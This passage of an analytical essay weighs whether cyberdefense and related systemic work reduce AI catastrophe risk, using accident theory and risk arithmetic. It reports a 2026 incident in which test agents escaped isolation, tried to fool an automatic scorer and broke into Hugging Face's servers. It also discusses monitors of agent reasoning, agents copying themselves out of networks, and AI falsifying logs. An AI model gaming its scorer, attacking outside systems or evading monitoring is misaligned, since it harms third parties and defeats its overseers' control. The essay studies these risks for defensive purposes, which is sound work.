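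The case for separate names is strongest for cyberdefense, which already has its own employers, conferences and budgets. Research on cooperation between AI agents is harder to place because it draws on game theory, economics and machine learning without belonging fully to any of them. Without AI safety funding, some of that research might not happen.

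## The reply that catastrophe arises from the whole sociotechnical system

Critics of systemic safety mostly compare it with work on AI systems themselves. Defenders answer that the AI system is only one part of what could go wrong. People build it under pressure from rivals and investors, managers decide when to release it, and governments regulate it well or badly. A technology together with the people, organisations, rules and pressures that shape its use is called a sociotechnical system, and defenders expect a catastrophe to come from the whole of it. Their argument has four premises:

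1. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes.
2. An AI catastrophe would be an accident of this kind.
3. Weakening the contributing causes lowers the risk.
4. Research that weakens them is AI safety research.

If all four are true, a cyberdefense, forecasting or cooperation project counts as AI safety work whenever it weakens a contributing cause of catastrophe, though its priority is a separate question.

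In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika used this reasoning to reject the common demand that safety researchers show that all their work directly reduces risk, which they considered simplistic. A researcher who must link a project to one specific failure has to describe a linear chain of causes, which leaves out feedback loops and remote or indirect causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika drew this view from engineers and sociologists who study industrial accidents.

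### Accidents with no root cause

Investigators usually describe an accident as a chain of events that starts with a root cause. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that the starting point is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add an earlier event. Investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person.

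One of Leveson's examples is a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked to fly an approach named Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer instead of ROZO. The letter R stood for a beacon near Bogotá, so the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake. For instance, the pilot didn't check the new course, the printed chart used R for Rozo, the airline hadn't warned its crews about duplicate names, and no international standard covered the navigation databases. Each explanation is enough to account for the events. She argues that preventing similar crashes requires dealing with all of them.

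An accident can happen even when every part works. At a chemical plant in England, programmers had set a computer to sound an alarm and leave the controls unchanged if it detected a fault. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, as programmed. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. No part had failed, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident.

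Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system and not to its parts. An engineer can test a valve's reliability, but its safety depends on the plant around it. In her accident model, legislators, regulators, managers and engineers each set limits on the level below and need feedback on whether those limits hold. Accidents happen when the limits are missing or nobody enforces them.

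*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) sorts the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest level is events, such as an explosion. The middle level is the conditions that produced those events, such as a badly designed valve. The top level is systemic causes, such as complacency or pressure to produce more. Leveson expects work on systemic causes to improve safety most, because the same causes contribute to many different accidents.

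### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), called the 1979 accident at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant a "normal accident". He meant that such an accident was bound to happen at some plant eventually because of the kind of system a nuclear plant is.

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow says that two features make a system prone to such accidents. One is complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, meaning that there is little slack or time to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can fill in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together, any one of which the operators could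 easily have handled alone. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse.

After a similar incident in Ohio, an engineer at the company that built the reactor wrote a memo warning about the same operator action. Nineteen months later, when the accident happened, the company still hadn't sent the warning to the plants. The manager who had the memo was busy with matters that seemed more urgent, including new safety standards, so Perrow doesn't put the delay down to bad communication.

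Perrow's work also gives the best support for the premise that weakening contributing causes lowers the risk. By his figures, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because other conditions were missing. Perrow's examples of these conditions include the wind direction, a nearby population that had no warning, and a poor emergency response. Changing any one of them might have prevented the Bhopal catastrophe even if the gas had still leaked.

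Perrow and Leveson disagree about Bhopal. Perrow considers it an avoidable accident caused by large mistakes, like the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and he says such accidents are far more common than what he calls normal accidents. Leveson traces it to a long series of cost cuts that left the plant so vulnerable that any slip could cause a disaster. But Perrow also blames production pressure for many avoidable accidents. The premise that accidents have many interacting causes is therefore fairly safe if those causes include pressure and bad management, but too strong if it means that most accidents come from combinations of failures that nobody could have foreseen.

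### False alarms during the Cold War

The close calls of the Cold War show how several harmless-looking causes can combine. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an air defense centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At one of them, in Wisconsin, someone had wired it incorrectly, so it signalled pilots to take off in aircraft armed with nuclear weapons. Officers discovered the mistake in time to stop the planes on the ground.

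In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations between the two countries were very poor, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the false alarm.

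In both cases, the danger came from alarms, sensors, procedures and political tension rather than a malfunctioning nuclear weapon. People could improve all of these without touching the weapons. Defenders of systemic safety want to make similar improvements to the conditions around AI.

The history is weaker evidence of how much such improvements help. Neither incident led to war, so nobody can say how close either came, and in both cases people caught the error. The Duluth alarm was itself a safety device. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, later argued that backup systems and safety devices may do more harm than good. According to Perrow, Sagan also found that these organisations often failed to learn from accidents because group interests and production pressure took priority over safety.

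### An equation for risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the factors that contribute to a danger with an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and this term covers how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much something is subjected to the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages it. A driver can reduce all three by slowing down, choosing safer roads and wearing a seatbelt. In this scheme, alignment research mainly reduces the hazard from the model itself, whereas systemic safety can reduce any of the three.

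Hendrycks and Mazeika say the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. Taking it literally, with invented numbers, helps to show where the argument works. Suppose thieves try four times a year to steal a model from an AI company. Half the attempts reach the computers that hold the model, and 10% of those succeed. The company can expect

4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 thefts a year

If better security halves the vulnerability to 5%, the expected number of thefts falls to 0.1. The chance of at least one theft in a year falls from about 19% to about 10%, so halving the vulnerability roughly halves the risk.

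Now suppose the thieves use AI to make 1,000 attempts a year. Halving the vulnerability still halves the expected number of thefts, from 50 to 25, but the thieves need only one copy of the model and are almost certain to get it either way. To bring the chance of a theft back below 20%, the company would have to cut the vulnerability from 10% to about 0.04%.

The equation is even less useful if the hazard can get around the defense completely. An AI system that could find a way past anything people built would do as well against a patched network as against an unpatched one.

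Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

A hospital that can restore its files in a day copes better with a cyberattack than one that needs a month. Doubling the ability to cope halves the risk. The authors point out that people might have no ability to cope if they lost control of a powerful AI system, and they conclude that the risk of such an event is unlimited.

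This makes trouble for their own argument, because half of a limitless risk is still limitless. On a literal reading, no safety measure would achieve anything against the worst catastrophes. It makes more sense to ask how likely a catastrophe is, and the paper does this elsewhere by counting "nines of reliability". A system that works with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were a constant 1% a year, civilisation would last about 100 years on average, and at 0.1% it would last about 1,000. This is a good reason to keep reducing a risk that already looks small. But halving a risk adds only 0.3 of a nine, and most work on contributing causes would probably do less than that.

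### Layers of defense

Systemic safety may also be worthwhile if it adds another layer of protection. Engineers call this defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself out of a company's network. It has to overcome its own training against such behaviour, a program that monitors its actions, and the network's security. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

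0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A fourth safeguard of the same quality would reduce this to 0.01%. Even a poor one that failed half the time would halve the risk. Under these assumptions, a better-protected network makes people safer even if alignment research makes no progress.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. Let c be the chance that the agent is able and inclined to defeat every safeguard at once, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the chances that each safeguard fails otherwise. Then

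chance of failure = c + (1 − c) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

The table compares the case with no such agent to one in which c is 5%.

| | No agent that can defeat everything | A 5% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Four safeguards | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| Three safeguards, with c halved | 0.1% | 2.6% |

When such an agent is a real possibility, reducing c achieves a lot more than adding another safeguard, which achieves almost nothing. Alignment research is largely an attempt to reduce c by making a very capable system less likely to want to get past the safeguards. People who disagree about systemic safety may be assuming different values of c.

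Safeguards can also fail together without any adversary. Leveson recounts that the Bhopal chemical plant had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them, and the company turned off the refrigeration. Reducing economic pressure could do more good than adding another layer, since the same pressure would weaken the new layer too.

AI poses a difficulty that chemical plants don't. *Engineering a safer world*, a 2026 essay named after a book by Leveson, applies her ideas to the loss of control over AI. Its author worked on models of this risk at Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The essay warns that AI can "act back" on every level of the hierarchy meant to control it. A system might falsify the logs that its operators rely on, or spread propaganda that weakens political oversight. Companies that automate their research would also have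 fewer employees who might blow the whistle.

The author takes this as a reason to strengthen the institutions around AI, partly with AI tools for foresight and coordination. But it is also a reason to doubt that the safeguards would fail independently, which supports the critics' emphasis on the system's goals.

### Catastrophe without a decisive failure

Work outside safety engineering supports the premise that an AI catastrophe would be an accident with many causes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and so look only at the last step before the harm. They added a third category, structural risks, which arise when a technology changes people's incentives.

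One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples concerns nuclear deterrence. A country is less likely to attack a rival that could strike back, and submarines and mobile launchers are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. If AI made them easy to find, each side might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack, and in a crisis its leaders would have more reason to strike first. This could happen even if the AI worked exactly as its designers intended and nobody used it for a crime. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite the view that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and fully or not at all.

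*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower catastrophe, in which people permanently lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI systems took over more of these roles, institutions would depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, companies that have replaced their workers could use the profits to lobby against limits on automation.

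Both works describe plausible mechanisms without showing how likely they are. If the mechanisms are real, making each AI system do what its user wants is not enough to prevent catastrophe, because the companies and governments that use the systems would still face the same pressures. This is a serious reply to the view that only misaligned goals matter. It supports research on incentives and institutions much more directly than it supports research on malware detectors.

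### If one failure is enough

Some people reject the comparison with industrial accidents because they expect the catastrophe to come from a misaligned superintelligence that needs only one opportunity. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people would have to align such a system correctly on the first critical attempt. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safer by studying their failures, but nobody would be left to study this one.

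A reader raised the same problem in a comment on *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, the third post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series. The reader wrote that improving safety should be iterative, but that a misaligned AI could kill everyone on "a first wrong try". The reader also asked why theories about systems that people built for other people should apply to something more intelligent than any human. In Leveson's model, the controller has to understand the process it controls well enough to keep it within limits, which a regulator can do with a refinery but perhaps not with a superintelligence.

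AI Safety Book, the website for Hendrycks's textbook, takes the opposite view in its conclusion on complex systems. It describes AI safety as a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort and flexible strategies, rather than a puzzle that can be solved once and for all. That is good advice if mistakes are survivable, but it does not address the view that the first serious mistake would leave no chance to recover.

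A better answer is that even a sudden catastrophe has earlier causes. Somebody would have had to build the system and decide to run it, perhaps because a rival was close behind or because managers had ignored a warning. *Engineering a safer world* makes this point about loss of control, describing it as a process that unfolds over time, even if one moment turns out to be the point of no return.

The critic can accept this and still deny that ordinary safeguards would help once a superintelligence was running. But less competition or better advice could make a company less likely to run a misaligned one in the first place. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company does so, and that the result is always catastrophe. Safeguards that act afterwards would make no difference, but lowering that chance to 30% would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

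Such a delay would have lasting value only if people used the time to learn how to align the system or agreed never to build it. Someone who expects a decisive failure therefore has reason to support some systemic work, mostly on the decisions that come before the failure, and to insist that alignment research continue at the same time.

### Which causes are worth weakening

Accident theory also gives reason to doubt the premise that weakening contributing causes lowers the risk. Removing one trigger does little when many others remain. Leveson writes that if a worker at Bhopal had not left out a metal disk while washing some pipes, something else would have triggered an accident. She quotes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that when one root cause is avoided, another often triggers the accident later.

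If attackers have a hundred other flaws in a network to choose from, fixing one is like putting back the disk at Bhopal. A method that finds and fixes most of the flaws, or a change in what a company rewards its managers for, would be more like restoring the plant's maintenance budget.

Some attempts to weaken a cause make matters worse. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could take over if the other had an error. All the software problems that testers found in flight came from the part that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow also argues that typical precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accidents. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

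Systemic safety tools could have the same fault. A network that many AI programs monitor and repair has more parts that can affect each other, and automatic repairs leave people less time to notice a mistake. The tools could still be useful, but researchers would have to test them inside the whole system, because testing a tool alone could miss these new failures.

Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, wrote that some systems are too dangerous to exist because no amount of effort can make them safe. He had earlier advised abandoning such systems, scaling them back, or redesigning them so that failures spread less easily. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" and offers a systems approach like Leveson's as an alternative. If Perrow's theory holds for the most capable AI, it supports not building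 such AI, and defenders of the three strands can't rely on him for much more than the claim that accidents have many causes.

### Whether the argument favours machine learning

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology accepts the sociotechnical view and draws conclusions that are awkward for systemic safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, published a week earlier. Dobbe complains that the report defines a system as AI models plus other components, such as interfaces and filters, and leaves out the people who use them. This definition hides ways of making AI safer that don't involve software, including training requirements, working procedures and bans.

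He also argues that people confuse safety with reliability. Safety can depend more on how people use a tool than on how well it works. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet airlines use them safely because crews receive new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe particularly criticizes adding software to fix faults in existing software, which he thinks companies do because redesigning the whole system would cost more. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that safety-critical systems should often use simpler models or something other than AI. His short policy brief relies mainly on lessons from older software, some of which may not apply to AI. But his central point follows from the same theory that Hendrycks and Mazeika use. If safety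 depends on the whole system, the theory gives no reason to treat machine learning tools as special.

Their own list of contributing factors supports him. It includes safety culture, the resources of safety teams, incentives, competition, regulation and the judgment of leaders. Forecasting tools might help with leaders' judgment, and cooperation research might reduce competition, but a government or a company board could do more about most of the list than a machine learning researcher could. The sociotechnical argument can show that some of these tools belong to AI safety, but not that they are the best way to weaken these causes.

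### Where the category would end

Counting all research that weakens a contributing cause as AI safety research amounts to applying the catastrophe test without a threshold, and it seems to include far too much. Better schools would produce more thoughtful voters and more careful engineers, and better public health would leave governments with fewer crises to distract them from AI. Both might slightly lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. Similarly, pilots have to be able to read, but nobody calls literacy research aviation safety research.

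Defenders could limit the category to projects that use machine learning, as the definition of systemic safety does. That would exclude most research on schools, but for a reason unrelated to danger. It would also exclude the training and procedures that Dobbe wants, while still including an AI tutor for schoolchildren.

Another possible limit is the separability test. In the version Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, researchers measure whether a method improves safety by more than a better model would have anyway. In one of their examples, methods for detecting unusual inputs improved without much change in the model's accuracy on its ordinary task. The test would not exclude schools, though, because reading lessons do not improve a model's general capabilities.

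A donor could also add a threshold, for example by ignoring any project that would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one in a million for each $1 million spent. Schools would probably fall below it, but so would much alignment research if its critics are right. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's test of what a project aims at would be easier to apply, but also easier to satisfy with a well-worded proposal.

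Leveson's theory suggests a more precise criterion. A project would count if its researchers could name a decision about building, releasing, running or containing AI systems, who makes it, and which constraint or feedback the project would improve. A tool that tells an AI company's security team when someone is copying a model would qualify, and so would research on how a regulator could check a company's safety tests. A course for the regulator's inspectors would also qualify, but general schooling would not, because it has no particular connection to any of these decisions.

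This limit keeps what is right in Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument. Researchers would not have to trace a single causal path from their project to a prevented disaster, and could point to feedback loops or several causes at once. But they would still have to explain how the project affects the control of AI, because otherwise nobody could tell a remote cause from an irrelevant one.

The theory doesn't require one field to take responsibility for everything that affects safety, either. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson asks that responsibility be "distributed in an appropriate way throughout the sociotechnical system". Schools and hospitals can help society handle AI well while teachers and doctors still judge their work by what it does for pupils and patients.

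## Cyberdefense: whether it lowers the risk from AI

Better computer security could lower the risk from AI along three paths. It could stop people from stealing or hijacking a dangerous model. It could limit AI-assisted attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, which might help start a war. It could protect third parties' computers from an AI system that acts beyond its instructions. Each path needs a different kind of security work, and the evidence from 2026 covers some steps in these paths much better than others.

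### Stolen or hijacked models

A laboratory may keep a dangerous model under control by, for example, training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how customers use it. Intruders who steal the model's weights can run the copy on their own computers, where the laboratory can't monitor it, and retrain it to drop its refusals. They may then use it for an attack or lose control of it themselves. In a hijacking, intruders change how the model behaves without taking it.

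This path requires securing AI itself. AI tools for cyberdefense help only if the laboratory uses them or if they repair software the laboratory runs.

Even perfect protection against theft would have limited value. Woodside and Hendrycks gave cyberdefense only a middle rating for importance, noting that reckless groups might build powerful systems themselves. If a rival is a year behind, preventing theft delays its access to a comparable model by about a year. Preventing theft matters more for groups that could never afford to train one.

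### Attacks on infrastructure

The path to war starts when AI makes large cyberattacks cheap and reliable, and someone uses AI to shut down a power grid. The country under attack blames a rival, rightly or wrongly, and the dispute grows into a great-power conflict. Each side then rushes to build AI weapons that it may not be able to control. Blocking this path requires using AI for security, because the defenses have to be on the grid's computers. Guarding model weights would help only if the attackers needed a stolen model.

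Some invented numbers show how the length of this path matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack causes a national blackout, a 5% chance that the blackout leads to a great-power conflict, and a 5% chance that the conflict produces a catastrophic weapon. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

Defenses that halve the chance of a blackout also halve the chance of the whole sequence, however many steps follow. But that lowers it by only 0.025 percentage points, from 0.05% to 0.025%.

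Tests in 2026 mostly measured whether AI can carry out such attacks, which is the start of this path. In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

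A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so it bears more directly on the risk of a blackout.

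Both networks were easier targets than many real ones. The models started with network access, faced no defenders, and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growing almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But the test has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so it can't show their limits.

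OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against better-protected software. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a level of cyber capability that requires stronger safeguards. It confirmed the classification on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

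- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is better evidence about protected software than AISI's, although OpenAI was judging its own model. It still doesn't show that Astra could cause a blackout, because grid operators can disconnect equipment or run it by hand.

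### AI systems that act outside their instructions

In the remaining path, which needs no thief or hostile government, an AI system with misaligned goals escapes the computers its designers meant to keep it on. It then finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's computers to obtain data, money or computing power. Woodside and Hendrycks considered cyberattacks one of the fastest ways for a superintelligence to influence the world.

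Alignment research tries to prevent an AI system from having misaligned goals. The laboratory's own security has to stop the system from escaping and thieves from stealing it. Using AI for security can protect everyone else if both fail.

A much milder version of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

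### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

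OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

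OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to customers was small, as the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

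OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service; they take it offline and make repairs |
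| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents begin to reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate serious security alerts from routine ones. After detecting the break-in, it had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and it reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. The 2021 agenda promoted AI for security in the hope of results like this.

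However, Hugging Face probably detected the agents too late to prevent most of the damage. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and the following Thursday the company wrote that it had detected them "earlier this week". Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had already slowed by Sunday morning, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that would help them fool the scorer.

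Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes, any day of the week.

OpenAI removed ExploitGym from its systems, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It restricted how its test computers connect to other systems and expanded the automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. OpenAI also paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, and restarted a large training run only on August 28.

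The software developer Willison (2026) noted that the supplier of OpenAI's internal service credited OpenAI in its release notes with finding eight flaws. Fixing them also protects every other customer that installs the new version.

### What the break-in shows about outside defenses

One reading of the incident is that outside defenses are part of containing AI. OpenAI failed to keep its agents in, so Hugging Face's security was the next barrier. If that security had been stronger, the agents might have got nothing. Hugging Face's records also helped OpenAI confirm within a day that its agents were responsible.

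The other reading is that the fault lay in the models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards, and general cyberdefense would fix neither. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the same conduct. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. Over one training run, agents became more likely to probe computers outside their task.

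The second reading explains the cause better. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own system raised the alarm only once the agents were inside. Stronger defenses there would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. The agents had already attacked one other outside service and might have looked for another target.

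OpenAI's later tests also suggest that changes to a model can make a large difference. The company gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but models sometimes recognise tests and behave better in them. OpenAI treats good alignment as one layer of protection and also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions.

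Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company at fault. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse most of the records.

Outside defenses are still useful as a second barrier, especially because containment may get harder. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They meant controls at AI laboratories, but the same doubt applies to everyone else's, since agents that can defeat a leading laboratory's security can probably defeat a hospital's.

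Repairing widely used software is therefore probably the most useful general work for this path, because it makes many possible targets safer at once. A better detector at one company protects only that company, and the agents can attack another target instead.

### What it shows about theft and war

The incident also has some bearing on model theft. On July 19 agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, including credentials for a service that stores its secrets. A thief would look for similar access. Afterwards OpenAI moved copies of the research model into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. If AI agents could get this far by accident, a government that directed such agents at a laboratory might get further. This is a strong reason to invest in securing AI, even if the agents' goals aren't misaligned.

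The most worrying detail for the path to war is how long it took to identify the attacker. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it did not know who was behind it or which model they had used. OpenAI identified the source four days later. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that the break-in would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. If the target had been a power grid during a military stand-off, leaders might have had to respond before anyone knew the attack was an accident.

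Nothing of the kind happened, and a break-in at a software company is weak evidence about how governments would react to a blackout. But the break-in suggests a specific use for AI in security, which is helping victims quickly work out who attacked them and whether anyone intended it. That work is much more clearly connected to the risk of war than ordinary malware detection is.

### Whether it matters who holds a model

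One criticism that Woodside and Hendrycks reported in 2022 is that AI systems are about equally safe or unsafe whoever controls them. If so, keeping a model out of the wrong hands achieves little, and spending time on cybersecurity won't help.

The break-in partly supports this view, since the agents did their damage while under the control of the company that built them. But OpenAI's later experiments suggest that control matters a great deal for present models. Giving a model the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers could reduce its tendency to attack surrounding computers during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, and a thief could leave those protections out. OpenAI could also stop using the research model once it understood the danger, but it could not have stopped a copy running on someone else's computers.

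The criticism is more convincing for a superintelligence with misaligned goals, because instructions and monitoring might not restrain it, whoever was in charge. Even so, theft would increase the number of groups that could run such a system, and a thief might run one that a laboratory had kept switched off because it recognised the danger.

### Attack research and early access for defenders

ExploitGym somewhat supports the 2022 post's warning about funding work on new means of attack. To choose suitable safeguards, OpenAI needed to know how well its models could attack software, and measuring that ability led to a real attack.

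Restrictions on attack skills can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The agents that had attacked the company were running without the usual cyber safeguards. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but did not conclude that commercial models should drop their filters. A commenter asked what a small company without powerful hardware should do.

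The warning is therefore more useful as advice about how to do attack research safely than as a reason to avoid all of it. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, and a convincing demonstration that attackers could use the flaw often helps get it repaired. Laboratories can isolate this work properly and limit who gets the results.

AI companies have started giving defenders early access to their strongest models for similar reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies and rival AI laboratories. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. For other users, Astra refused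 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected its safeguards to block some legitimate security work at first, which makes access for trusted defenders more important.

AISI wrote in May that defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws. This is encouraging, but the defenders were describing their own work, and they reported finding flaws rather than preventing attacks. Attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

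Suppose that defenders with early access to an AI model find 1,000 serious flaws, that programmers can repair 100 a month, and that attackers get a comparable model after four months. By then the programmers will have repaired 400 flaws, leaving 600. If the defenders had found 2,000 flaws, the programmers would still have repaired only 400. A longer head start or faster repairs would do more good than finding more flaws. Attackers would also have reason to steal the list of unrepaired flaws.

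A good evaluation of these programmes would compare how quickly members and similar non-members repair serious flaws, and how often intruders get into each group's systems. To show an effect on AI risk, it would also have to count how many of the repairs protect AI laboratories, critical infrastructure, or software that a runaway agent could use to spread.

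## Forecasting: whether better predictions lower the risk from AI

A forecast protects people only if someone acts on it, whereas a software patch protects a computer even if its owner never hears about the flaw. The case for forecasting research therefore depends on what decision-makers do as well as on how accurate the forecasts are.

### Three kinds of forecasting work

"Forecasting" can refer to at least three kinds of work. One is predicting AI progress, which has mostly been done by people rather than AI systems, through surveys, expert panels and scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of how AI might advance extremely fast. Another is building AI forecasters, systems that estimate the probability of world events such as an election result or a war. A third is building advisory tools that would raise considerations a leader has missed. Woodside and Hendrycks also wanted these tools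 to find inconsistencies in a leader's thinking.

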